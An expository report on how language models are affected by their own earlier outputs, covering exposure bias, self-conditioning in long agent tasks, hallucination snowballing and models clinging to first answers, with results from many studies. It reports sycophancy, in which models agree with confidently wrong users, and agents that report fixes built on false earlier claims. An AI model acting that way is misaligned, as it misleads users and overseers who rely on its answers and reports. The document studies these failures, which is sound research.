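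In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), robotics researchers Ross, Gordon and Bagnell worked out how bad the mismatch could get. They consider a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations an expert encounters. If someone put it back on the expert's path after every step, it would make about $T\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps. Without those corrections, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead it into unfamiliar situations where it keeps making mistakes for all the remaining steps.

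A simple case is a model that has to keep repeating a symbol by copying the last one, with a 0.1% chance of switching to the other symbol at each step. A switch makes every later output wrong until another switch reverses it. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives the expected number of wrong outputs:

| Steps | If someone corrects each mistake | If the model reads its own outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
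| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 |

Here, errors become more common as the run goes on, unlike in the example of careful and careless programmers. How fast they accumulate depends on how easily the learner can recover. If it can get back on track within a few steps, the total number of errors grows only in proportion to $T$. An agent that runs its tests after every edit has a chance to recover this quickly, at least if it responds to the failures.

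Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner act, ask the expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, add those answers to the training data, and repeat. For text, there is rarely an expert who can say what the best next word would be after a wrong one. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried a substitute that needs no such expert. Before each word in training, their software randomly chose whether the model would read the correct previous word or its own guess, and the probability of using the guess increased as training went on.

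In a test on image captions, replacing some of the correct earlier words with the model's own guesses during training raised the score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. A model that always read its own guesses from the start of training scored 11.2, presumably because the early guesses were too poor to learn from. Using random words instead of the model's guesses gave 29.2, so part of the benefit seems to come from practice with any kind of error in the earlier words.

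The method has a flaw, which Ranzato and colleagues illustrate with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", training still pushes it to produce the fifth word of the original, which is "walk" again. Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that the objective is improper, meaning a model could minimise it without learning the true distribution of the text.

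Ranzato and colleagues instead let the model finish the sentence itself and trained it with reinforcement learning, which scores the result and makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. They began with ordinary training, then had the model write the last few words of each sentence, and gradually extended this to the whole sentence. Scores rose from 13.0 to 16.2 for summaries, from 17.7 to 20.7 for translations and from 27.8 to 29.2 for captions. We can't attribute all of these gains to reduced exposure bias, because the new method also trained the model directly on the measure used in the test.

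Self-delusion and exposure bias are easy to confuse because both cause errors when a model reads its own output. Ortega and colleagues distinguish them by considering a perfect learner with unlimited data. Exposure bias would shrink because the learner would have learned what an expert would do in any situation, but self-delusion would remain because the data would still omit what the expert knew.

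### Training on its own runs

Developers now train most models further after pretraining, and much of that training is reinforcement learning on the models' own outputs. In principle this addresses both problems. The model trains on episodes that include its own mistakes, and it earns reward for recovering from them. Its past actions also stop giving it false information. The expert's choice of box 1 depended on something the model couldn't see, but the model's own choice depends only on its context and a random draw, so when it opens box 1, its records will show a frog half the time.

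Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this argument with a padlock game. The lock has 15 switches. The correct setting is the same in every game for ten of them and random for the other five. A small model learned from experts who knew the full code, so it expected the lock to open once it had set the last switches, even though it had only guessed their positions. After further training on its own games, the gap between its expectations and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, on a scale where zero means no delusion. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the further training mainly reduced its false confidence.

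Douglas and colleagues also give a language example, in which a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", reads its guess, and from then on treats Maxwell as the author. They expect training a model on its own outputs to reduce such errors, but they tested only small models on toy games and left full-scale language models to future work.

Reinforcement learning may not remove the habit completely. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained version. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training under this constraint as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution, so old habits could become rarer without disappearing. Training also discourages a habit only when the habit lowers reward. If an agent's first guess about a bug is usually right on its training tasks,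 acting on that guess will usually earn reward, and training may strengthen the tendency. The agent could then rely too much on its guesses on harder tasks, where they are less often right.

However, training could teach a model to treat its own text differently from text from other sources. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word the model observes and the same word written by the model, as an intervention, as two different symbols. The role labels in a chat could distinguish the two. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports evidence that models react differently to their own text after such training.

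Errors in context can mislead even models that write out their reasoning before answering. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave such models a wrong draft, told them it was wrong and warned them not to copy its answer. They still did substantially worse than with no draft. In a puzzle where the solver must make 24 from four given numbers, their attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong draft. Trust in the draft's answer can't be the whole explanation, since the models had been told that the draft was wrong. They may have been continuing the text as a poor solver would, or just copying the draft's pattern.

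### Old habits in conversation

If models follow their earlier behaviour, that behaviour should persist from one answer to the next. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for this persistence in three behaviours: wrong answers to factual questions, refusals, and sycophancy. They counted a model as sycophantic if it agreed with a user who confidently gave a wrong answer, or failed to confirm a right answer from a user who sounded unsure. They used two datasets for each behaviour and three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model-dataset pair, they generated 100 conversations of 20 turns, with each question similar to the one before.

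The first measure uses only the answers. It adds the probability that a behaviour recurs after occurring to the probability that it stays absent after being absent. This sum, called the trace, equals 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. On SORRY-Bench, a set of inappropriate requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after complying, so they complied again 67% of the time. That gives a trace of 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The average over all six datasets was 1.31.

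The second measure uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Simhi and colleagues took the hidden state at the first token of each answer, averaged these states separately for answers with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. A wide angle means that the model represents the two cases very differently.

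The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 18 pairs of model and dataset (1 would mean an identical ordering). When a model switched behaviour between answers, its hidden state turned through only 77% of the full angle on average, as if it retained a trace of the earlier one. Simhi and colleagues call this a "geometric trap", meaning that the further apart the two states are, the harder it is for the model to leave its current one.

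They then ran two checks, shown in the third and fourth columns below. First, they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. Second, for Llama only, they compared answers to the same question when the model's previous behaviour differed.

| Dataset | Trace, similar questions | Trace, shuffled questions | Trace, same question (Llama only) | Angle, similar questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
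| Natural Questions (wrong answers) | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 10–12° |
| TriviaQA (wrong answers) | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 6–14° |
| SORRY-Bench (refusals) | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 43–67° |
| Do-Not-Answer (refusals) | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 34–54° |
| Sycophancy, user right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 15–28° |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 23–28° |

Shuffling removed most of the persistence. Simhi and colleagues conclude that earlier behaviour carries over only when the conversation stays on one topic. But similar questions tend to get similar answers even from a model with no memory. If a model refuses one request for help with a fraud, it will probably refuse the next one too, whatever it said before. That could account for much of the first column of figures, and the fourth column supports this reading, because most of the persistence in refusals disappears when the question is the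 same. (The comparison is rough, since the first column averages three models.)

The small remaining effect may not come from the model's own words either. The software always chose the most probable token, so the model's previous answer could differ only if something earlier in the conversation differed. That earlier text was still in the context and could have changed the next answer directly.

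The geometric evidence doesn't establish why a model follows its earlier outputs. Shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but barely changed the angles, so a wide angle alone can't be enough to make a model persist. Much of the correlation between angle and persistence also comes from differences between behaviours, since refusals score high on both measures and wrong answers score low on both. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their work "does not strictly demonstrate causality", although the conference's lay summary of *Old Habits Die Hard* describes earlier responses as confining the model's internal state.

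They also computed the trace for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models that have since been superseded. They left out refusals because the companies' filters would have interfered. The trace ranged from 0.99 to 1.14 on factual questions and on sycophancy towards users who were wrong. When the user was right but unsure, it reached 1.23 for GPT-5 and 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5.

Replacing only the model's previous answer, for example a refusal with a helpful reply, would show whether that answer affects the next one. To test the geometric trap, an experimenter would have to shift the hidden state itself and see whether the behaviour changed.

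## Do a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely?

In the simplest account of a long task, earlier outputs play no part. The model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake, so its chance of getting $t$ steps right in a row is $p^t$. Setting this to one half gives the half-success length:

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

The half-success length is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. When $p$ is close to 1, it is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can work ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains on long tasks. They then tested whether the error rate stays constant and found that it doesn't, partly because models made more errors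 when their context already contained errors of their own. They call this self-conditioning.

### Before and after the first error

Self-conditioning can't make a model's first error happen sooner, because until then the context contains none of the model's own errors. Other things the model wrote, or the length of the context, might cause that first error. Self-conditioning can change how often the model errs afterwards and whether it recovers.

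Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of making a mistake on any turn until their first mistake. On all later turns, the chance stays at 1% for one model and rises to 10% for the other.

| | Stays at 1% | Rises to 10% after the first error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of 100 turns with no error | 37% | 37% |
| Half-success length | 69 turns | 69 turns |
| Accuracy at turn 100 | 99% | 93% |
| Average number of errors in 100 turns | 1.0 | 4.3 |

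A researcher who recorded only whether each run was perfect would find no difference between the two models. Sinha and colleagues' "task accuracy" is a measure of this kind, so their results on how long models can go without a mistake are not evidence about self-conditioning. They measure self-conditioning with "turn accuracy", which counts an answer as right if it correctly updates the previous answer, even if the previous answer was wrong.

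This way of scoring separates new mistakes from inherited ones. If a model keeping a running total writes 57 instead of 56 and then adds 10 to get 67, the total is still wrong, but the model has only carried its old mistake forward. If it writes 68, it has made a new mistake, which is the kind that self-conditioning makes more common.

### Choosing the errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with only the new total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. The researchers tested two families of open models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), without letting them reason before answering.

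All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would need to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that, so the error rate probably rose before the first mistake, which self-conditioning can't explain. The rise may be partly because the first turn is easier, since the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add. The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so the mistakes came from keeping the total.

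To see what errors in the history do, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's side of the conversation. They replaced its earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at a later turn. If $A_1$ is accuracy at turn 1 and $A_{100}(e)$ is accuracy at turn 100 when a fraction $e$ of the earlier answers are wrong, the total decline splits into two parts:

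$$A_1 - A_{100}(e) = \big[A_1 - A_{100}(0)\big] + \big[A_{100}(0) - A_{100}(e)\big]$$

The first bracket is the decline when the history is fully correct, which must come from the length of the conversation rather than from errors. The second compares conversations of equal length that differ only in their errors, so it is the decline due to self-conditioning.

| Models | Turn 100, every earlier answer correct | Turn 100, more earlier answers wrong |
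| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 and Gemma3, no thinking | Below turn 1, but better in larger models | Accuracy falls further |
| Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, no thinking (all above 200 billion parameters) | Almost perfect | Accuracy falls |
| Qwen3, thinking | Stable | Stable, even with every answer wrong |

The very large models without thinking handled 100 turns almost perfectly when the history was correct, so nearly all of their decline came from errors in the history. Greater size helped with length but didn't remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest the same reason as for buggy code, that larger models are better at continuing a pattern.

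As in the Codex test, the experimenters planted the errors, and a model might react differently to its own. The experiment also shows an effect on only one very repetitive task, where every earlier answer is an example of what the model must do next. An agent's errors are usually more varied, and I expect a wrong file name at step 3 to affect step 50 less than a wrong total affects the next total.

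### Do thinking models escape the effect?

Sinha and colleagues propose two explanations for the Qwen3 thinking models' stability. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the task right rather than to continue the context. Or they may have been less exposed to their past work, because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns and they approached each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier totals. (The user's words were all still in the context, so a model could add up the numbers from the beginning.)

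A further test by Sinha and colleagues doesn't settle which explanation is right. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step. But they lacked the thinking models' training, and their old reasoning was also kept in the context because they stopped reasoning without it. Separating the explanations would require leaving a thinking model's own flawed reasoning in its context. The answer matters for current agents because the newest Claude and GPT models keep their reasoning from earlier turns by default.

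There appears to be no published repeat of the running-total experiment on thinking models released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the wrong drafts in *Contextual Drag*. In its main test, the prompt told the models to check each draft but not that it was wrong. These are the results on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
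| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 20% | 11% |

So one wrong draft can make Qwen3 thinking models perform much worse, even though they can ignore a hundred wrong totals. A likely reason is that a draft contains a whole line of reasoning about the same problem, and the prompt directs the model to read it. Other models wrote these drafts, but GPT-OSS-20B also got worse from round to round when it revised its own answers.

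Stronger models also make fewer errors that could lead to others. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had GPT-OSS-120B compute a cryptographic hash through 196 tool calls, each depending on the one before. It returned the correct result in most completed runs. If any uncorrected error ruins the result, this success rate requires more than 99.6% accuracy per call. Thinking may also help models recover from errors. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on tests that reward step-by-step computation, but ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

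### What whole-task success rates can reveal

If mistakes made further mistakes more likely, we might expect agents to do especially badly on long tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) examined results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on tasks timed by how long they take people. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate then has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

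If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

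In February 2026 he changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted evidence from a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if $k = 1$ and falls with length if $k$ is below 1. The estimated value of $k$ was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If the success rate is 50% on one task, then on a task twice as long it would be 25% with a constant hazard rate, 35% with the agents' value of $k$, and 41% with the human value.

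A falling hazard doesn't rule out self-conditioning, because the curves compare short tasks with long ones, not early and late steps of the same run, and tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of half the tasks and a 10% chance in each minute of the other half. It gets through the first ten minutes of 63% of the tasks, and through the next ten minutes of 75% of those that remain, because most of the remaining tasks are easy. The overall hazard falls even though it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

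These curves also don't show how often an agent recovers from its errors. If an agent errs on a fraction $e$ of steps and fixes a fraction $r$ of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error at each step is $e(1-r)$. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and fixes nothing has the same half-success length, 69 steps, as one that errs on 10% and fixes nine errors in ten. Self-conditioning would lower $r$, but a higher $e$ could produce the same curve of final results.

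*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses invented figures to show that recovery can make a large difference. In its example, an agent goes wrong on 3% of steps, and each step it spends off course carries a 5% risk of irreversible failure. If it never recovers, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% do. Researchers have to examine what happens within runs to find out whether an agent's errors reduce its chance of recovery.

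### Errors in agent runs

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They checked the annotations for cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake or misjudged its progress because of something it had written. They estimated that such cases made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping).

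These percentages are weak evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. Nobody reran the tasks without the earlier mistakes, and a task hard enough to cause one mistake may well cause the next. In many of the cases, the agent also repeats an old error rather than making a new one. Sinha and colleagues themselves warn that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective.

Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, which they had Claude annotate. The first fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The agents may have trusted their own earlier statements, or they may have overlooked the evidence for some other reason.

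Comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task removes some of the differences in difficulty. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares three runs per task and defines the usual path by the tools that most of the successful runs used. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite its finding that after one call off this path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. However, an unusual call isn't always an error, and it changes what the agent sees next as well as what it has written.

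*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on an agent. In ALFWorld, a simulated home, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs with no failed actions, but in only 6.7% of those where failed actions and their error messages filled at least 40% of the record. To separate the effect of this text from the difficulty of the task, the researchers paused runs partway and made copies. They inserted failed actions that left the home unchanged into some copies, and neutral turns of the same length into others. The agent then continued with the same number of actions left in both versions. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

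| Where inserted | Turns added | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Extra harm from failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the way through | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| Halfway through | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

The failures did extra harm in every comparison, but when three turns were added, about two thirds of the loss came simply from adding text. The extra harm was two to four points, far smaller than the 33-point gap between clean and error-filled runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the worst runs contained much more failure text, but task difficulty probably accounts for much of the gap. Each failed turn also includes an error message from the environment, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the agent's own output and an observation.

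### A counter that follows its last value

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) tracked several kinds of error within the same run. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a counter that went up by one, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag the repeat instead. It also had to copy a random token, to check that it was still reading the input. The model's own answers stayed in its history, whether right or wrong.

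In some runs, Serval put extra text before each record. One version consisted of irrelevant prose and made-up codes.

| What the model had to do | No extra text | Irrelevant text before each record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the counter | No errors in 8,000 steps | At least one error in 20 of 20 runs |
| Copy the code and add the numbers | Errors on 0.8% of steps | Errors on 0.6% of steps |
| Recognise repeats | Error rate rises from 0.2% to 1.1% after step 200 | No clear difference |

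The rise in errors on repeats may not be due to self-conditioning, because the hardest repeats, whose codes had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, could occur only late in a run. False alarms also became more common as the codes accumulated. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. These numbers are small, but self-conditioning can't have caused those errors.

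The counter errors under irrelevant text also began without any earlier counter error to copy. Even a helpful list of the codes already seen, which reduced errors on repeats, made the counter fail in all 20 runs. Serval tested whether the list's relevance mattered by replacing its codes with irrelevant ones in the same layout. The counter failed in 19 of 20 runs with each list, and the comparison was inconclusive.

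Serval then changed one of the model's own lines so that its counter was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. This is consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that earlier answers shape later ones, but it isn't self-conditioning in their sense, because each new line correctly added one to the line before and so would be correct by turn accuracy.

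The studies differ on whether models can keep track of a value. Without extra text, models never lost count in Serval's task, but they quickly made errors in Sinha and colleagues' running total. Much of this difference comes from the tasks, since models had to look up and add two-digit numbers at every turn to keep the total, while the counter only went up by one. Serval tested one family of models on a single task in French, so it is unclear how far the result applies to agents.

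### Remedies

If errors in the context cause further errors, removing them should improve accuracy. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only the most recent turns, and accuracy improved as this window shrank. The task was to keep a running total, so the model needed only the last total from earlier turns. An agent that couldn't see its early steps could lose track of why it was taking its current one. A smaller window also shortens the context, so the removal of errors may not be the only reason accuracy improved.

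Telling models to recheck the previous total before each update helped Gemma3 models in early turns, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy later collapsed faster. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking the majority answer from many samples gave Gemma3-12B only a small gain. Voting removes errors that differ between samples, but samples that all read the same flawed history may make the same mistake.

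A more effective approach is to keep the important values outside the model's own writing. In Serval's runs with irrelevant text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when every message was preceded by an exact reminder of the last correct value, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the correct count, 4 recovered and stayed correct, and 4 recovered but later made errors again.

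*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a similar benefit in 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock and other changing quantities. With the full history, the accuracy of three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions didn't get harder. When a correct summary of the current state replaced the history, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. The summary removed old errors, shortened the context and supplied the right answer so far, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. In both studies, the correct state came from software that already had it, and real agents often lack such software.

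Training an agent to make fewer errors avoids the need to remove them from its history. Wang, An and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for valid actions as well as for success. Its success rate in ALFWorld was 41.2%, compared with 31.2% after training on success alone, and failures made up 2.8% of its history instead of 8.7%. Some of the gain may come from choosing better actions rather than from having fewer errors in its history.

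Erasing a mistake from an agent's record can make further mistakes more likely, because the original mistake may still exist in a file or database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 moments at which an agent had saved a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They measured recovery as the share of the next few values that were correct at the end. Recovery was 66% with a truthful note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% with a neutral note. When they rewrote the record to show the agent saving the correct value, recovery fell from 50% to 44%.

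A second experiment kept the agent's action the same and varied both the message reporting its result and whether the database had actually changed. When the database had not changed, a success message lowered the task completion rate to 28%, from 45% with a failure message. When it had changed, a success message raised the rate to 49%, from 38% with a failure message.

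## Does a model stand by claims it has already made?

The errors in the running-total and counter experiments were mostly slips, such as a wrong sum. A statement like "rates.py is the cause" is a claim, which an agent can later defend, act on or withdraw. An agent that stands by a false claim may make no further slips. It could edit rates.py without a typing error, run the tests properly and report in good faith that it had fixed the problem.

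### Answering before reasoning

Chatbots in early 2023 usually answered a question before explaining the answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when the answer was wrong. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, designed so that a model that answered wrongly would have to invent a specific fact to support its answer. All the questions in a set had the same correct answer.

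| Question | Correct answer | Invented support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this number prime? (All were primes between 1,000 and 20,000.) | Yes | A factorisation |
| Was there ever a US senator who represented this state and attended this college? | No | A named senator |
| Given these 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can you get from this city to that one? | No | A flight that isn't on the list |

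When asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a large number is prime or whether a route exists, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did 96% of the time. A model does only a limited amount of computation before each token, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, these questions take more sequential steps than that limit allows. The first word is therefore partly a guess, but it stays in the context, and a coherent explanation has to agree with it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 10733 wasn't prime because it equals 3 × 3577, which is actually 10731.

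The researchers then asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 10733 is divisible by 3, and it answered no. They checked the claims behind the other wrong answers in the same way, and ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. Zhang, Press and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model makes a false claim to support an earlier one, although it can recognise the new claim as false when asked separately. Lack of knowledge can't explain most of these claims. But the percentages may overstate the models' knowledge, because every mistake put to them was a false claim, and a model inclined to answer "no" would have scored well.

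Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut the error rate to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. Reasoning stays in the context too, so an error in it can affect the answer. In one case, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had two, then chose the one that didn't exist.

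Thinking models now reason before they answer, so they no longer have to guess in the first word. This helps when the model already has the information it needs to work out the answer. The agent in the rates.py run claimed that one file was wrong before it had opened either, so it could not have used reasoning to work out which one was wrong. Reasoning would have helped only by leading it to delay the claim.

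### Showing or hiding the first answer

A separate session can show that a model can recognize its claim as wrong, but it doesn't measure how much the earlier claim changes the next answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured this by hiding the claim. They put 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities to Gemma 3 12B, then asked for a final answer to each. In half the conditions, they replaced the model's first answer with "xx".

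The second prompt also included advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% to 100%. The researchers measured the answering model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, after adjusting them to match how often it was right.

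The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. It never changed its answer when it could see its first answer and the advice was blank.

It is sensible for a model to keep its answer when it has received no new information. But seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, which makes less sense, because software had drawn the answer from the model's own probabilities and so it carried no new information about the city. This is the same self-delusion as in the prize-or-frog problem.

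The same experiment found that the model gave too much weight to criticism. If the model's confidence in its first answer is $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

This falls below one half exactly when $p$ is less than $a$, so the model should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own first answer. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip and shouldn't change anything. But with its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time when its confidence in that answer had been below 0.77. The threshold rose to 0.92 with a 60% adviser and 0.96 with a 70% adviser. Across all adviser accuracies, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far.

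The table shows the average gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the confidence Bayes' rule would give. A positive number means the model was too confident.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Blank | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Opposing | Shown | +0.09 | −0.25 |

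When Gemma could see its answer and the advice opposed it, the two biases nearly cancelled, and it switched 39% of the time. GPT-4o was swayed much more by opposing advice, switching 84% of the time under the same conditions. Whether a model stands by a claim therefore depends on the model and on what challenges the claim. o1-preview, an early thinking model, was also more likely to keep an answer it could see. It switched 18% of the time with its answer shown and 43% with it hidden. All of these models are now old. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports a similar preference for first choices in tests of 19 models, using tasks adapted from human psychology.

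Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why the model kept its answers:

- They asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it wasn't just copying.
- They invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Seeing the first answer still reduced switching, from 33% to 17%. The bias therefore doesn't depend on the model having to rely on its memory of geography.
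- They told the model that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with a switching rate of 33% when the answer was shown and 31% when it was hidden.

They conclude from the last result that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. But in that experiment they also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown. An answer from a source of unknown accuracy is weak evidence, so a model that was only weighing evidence might ignore it too.

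### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

People who write an essay for a view they don't hold often move towards that view, especially if they feel they chose to write it. Psychologists usually explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tried the same procedure on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about an unrelated topic. It then rated Putin on four questions, with instructions to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge.

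In the second of their two studies, they ordered the model to write a particular essay in half of the 900 runs. In the other half, they said it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table shows the average ratings, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered | Offered a choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
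| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the two kinds of essay was 1.76 without a choice and 2.32 with one, so about three quarters of the effect appeared without a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may have a simpler explanation, since a model that has just read praise will tend to produce more of it. They argue that this can't explain the increase when the model had a choice. Essay quality didn't explain the increase either, according to ratings by Claude 3.5. They think the increase suggests a functional counterpart of the human self.

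In a reply, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues point out that apparently irrelevant details of a prompt can greatly change a model's responses, and the two conditions did differ in wording. They also found that the slant of an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. In *Reply to Cummins et al.*, Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate this evidence, and that they never claimed the model was sentient.

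The critics' result seems to conflict with the latitude experiment, in which an answer from someone else had no effect. But that answer was only the letter "b", whereas an essay gives reasons that could persuade a reader whoever wrote it. An agent's earlier output contains both short claims like "Rates.py is the cause", which are closer to the letter, and long analyses of why the rates must be wrong, which are closer to the essay.

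### When an observation contradicts the claim

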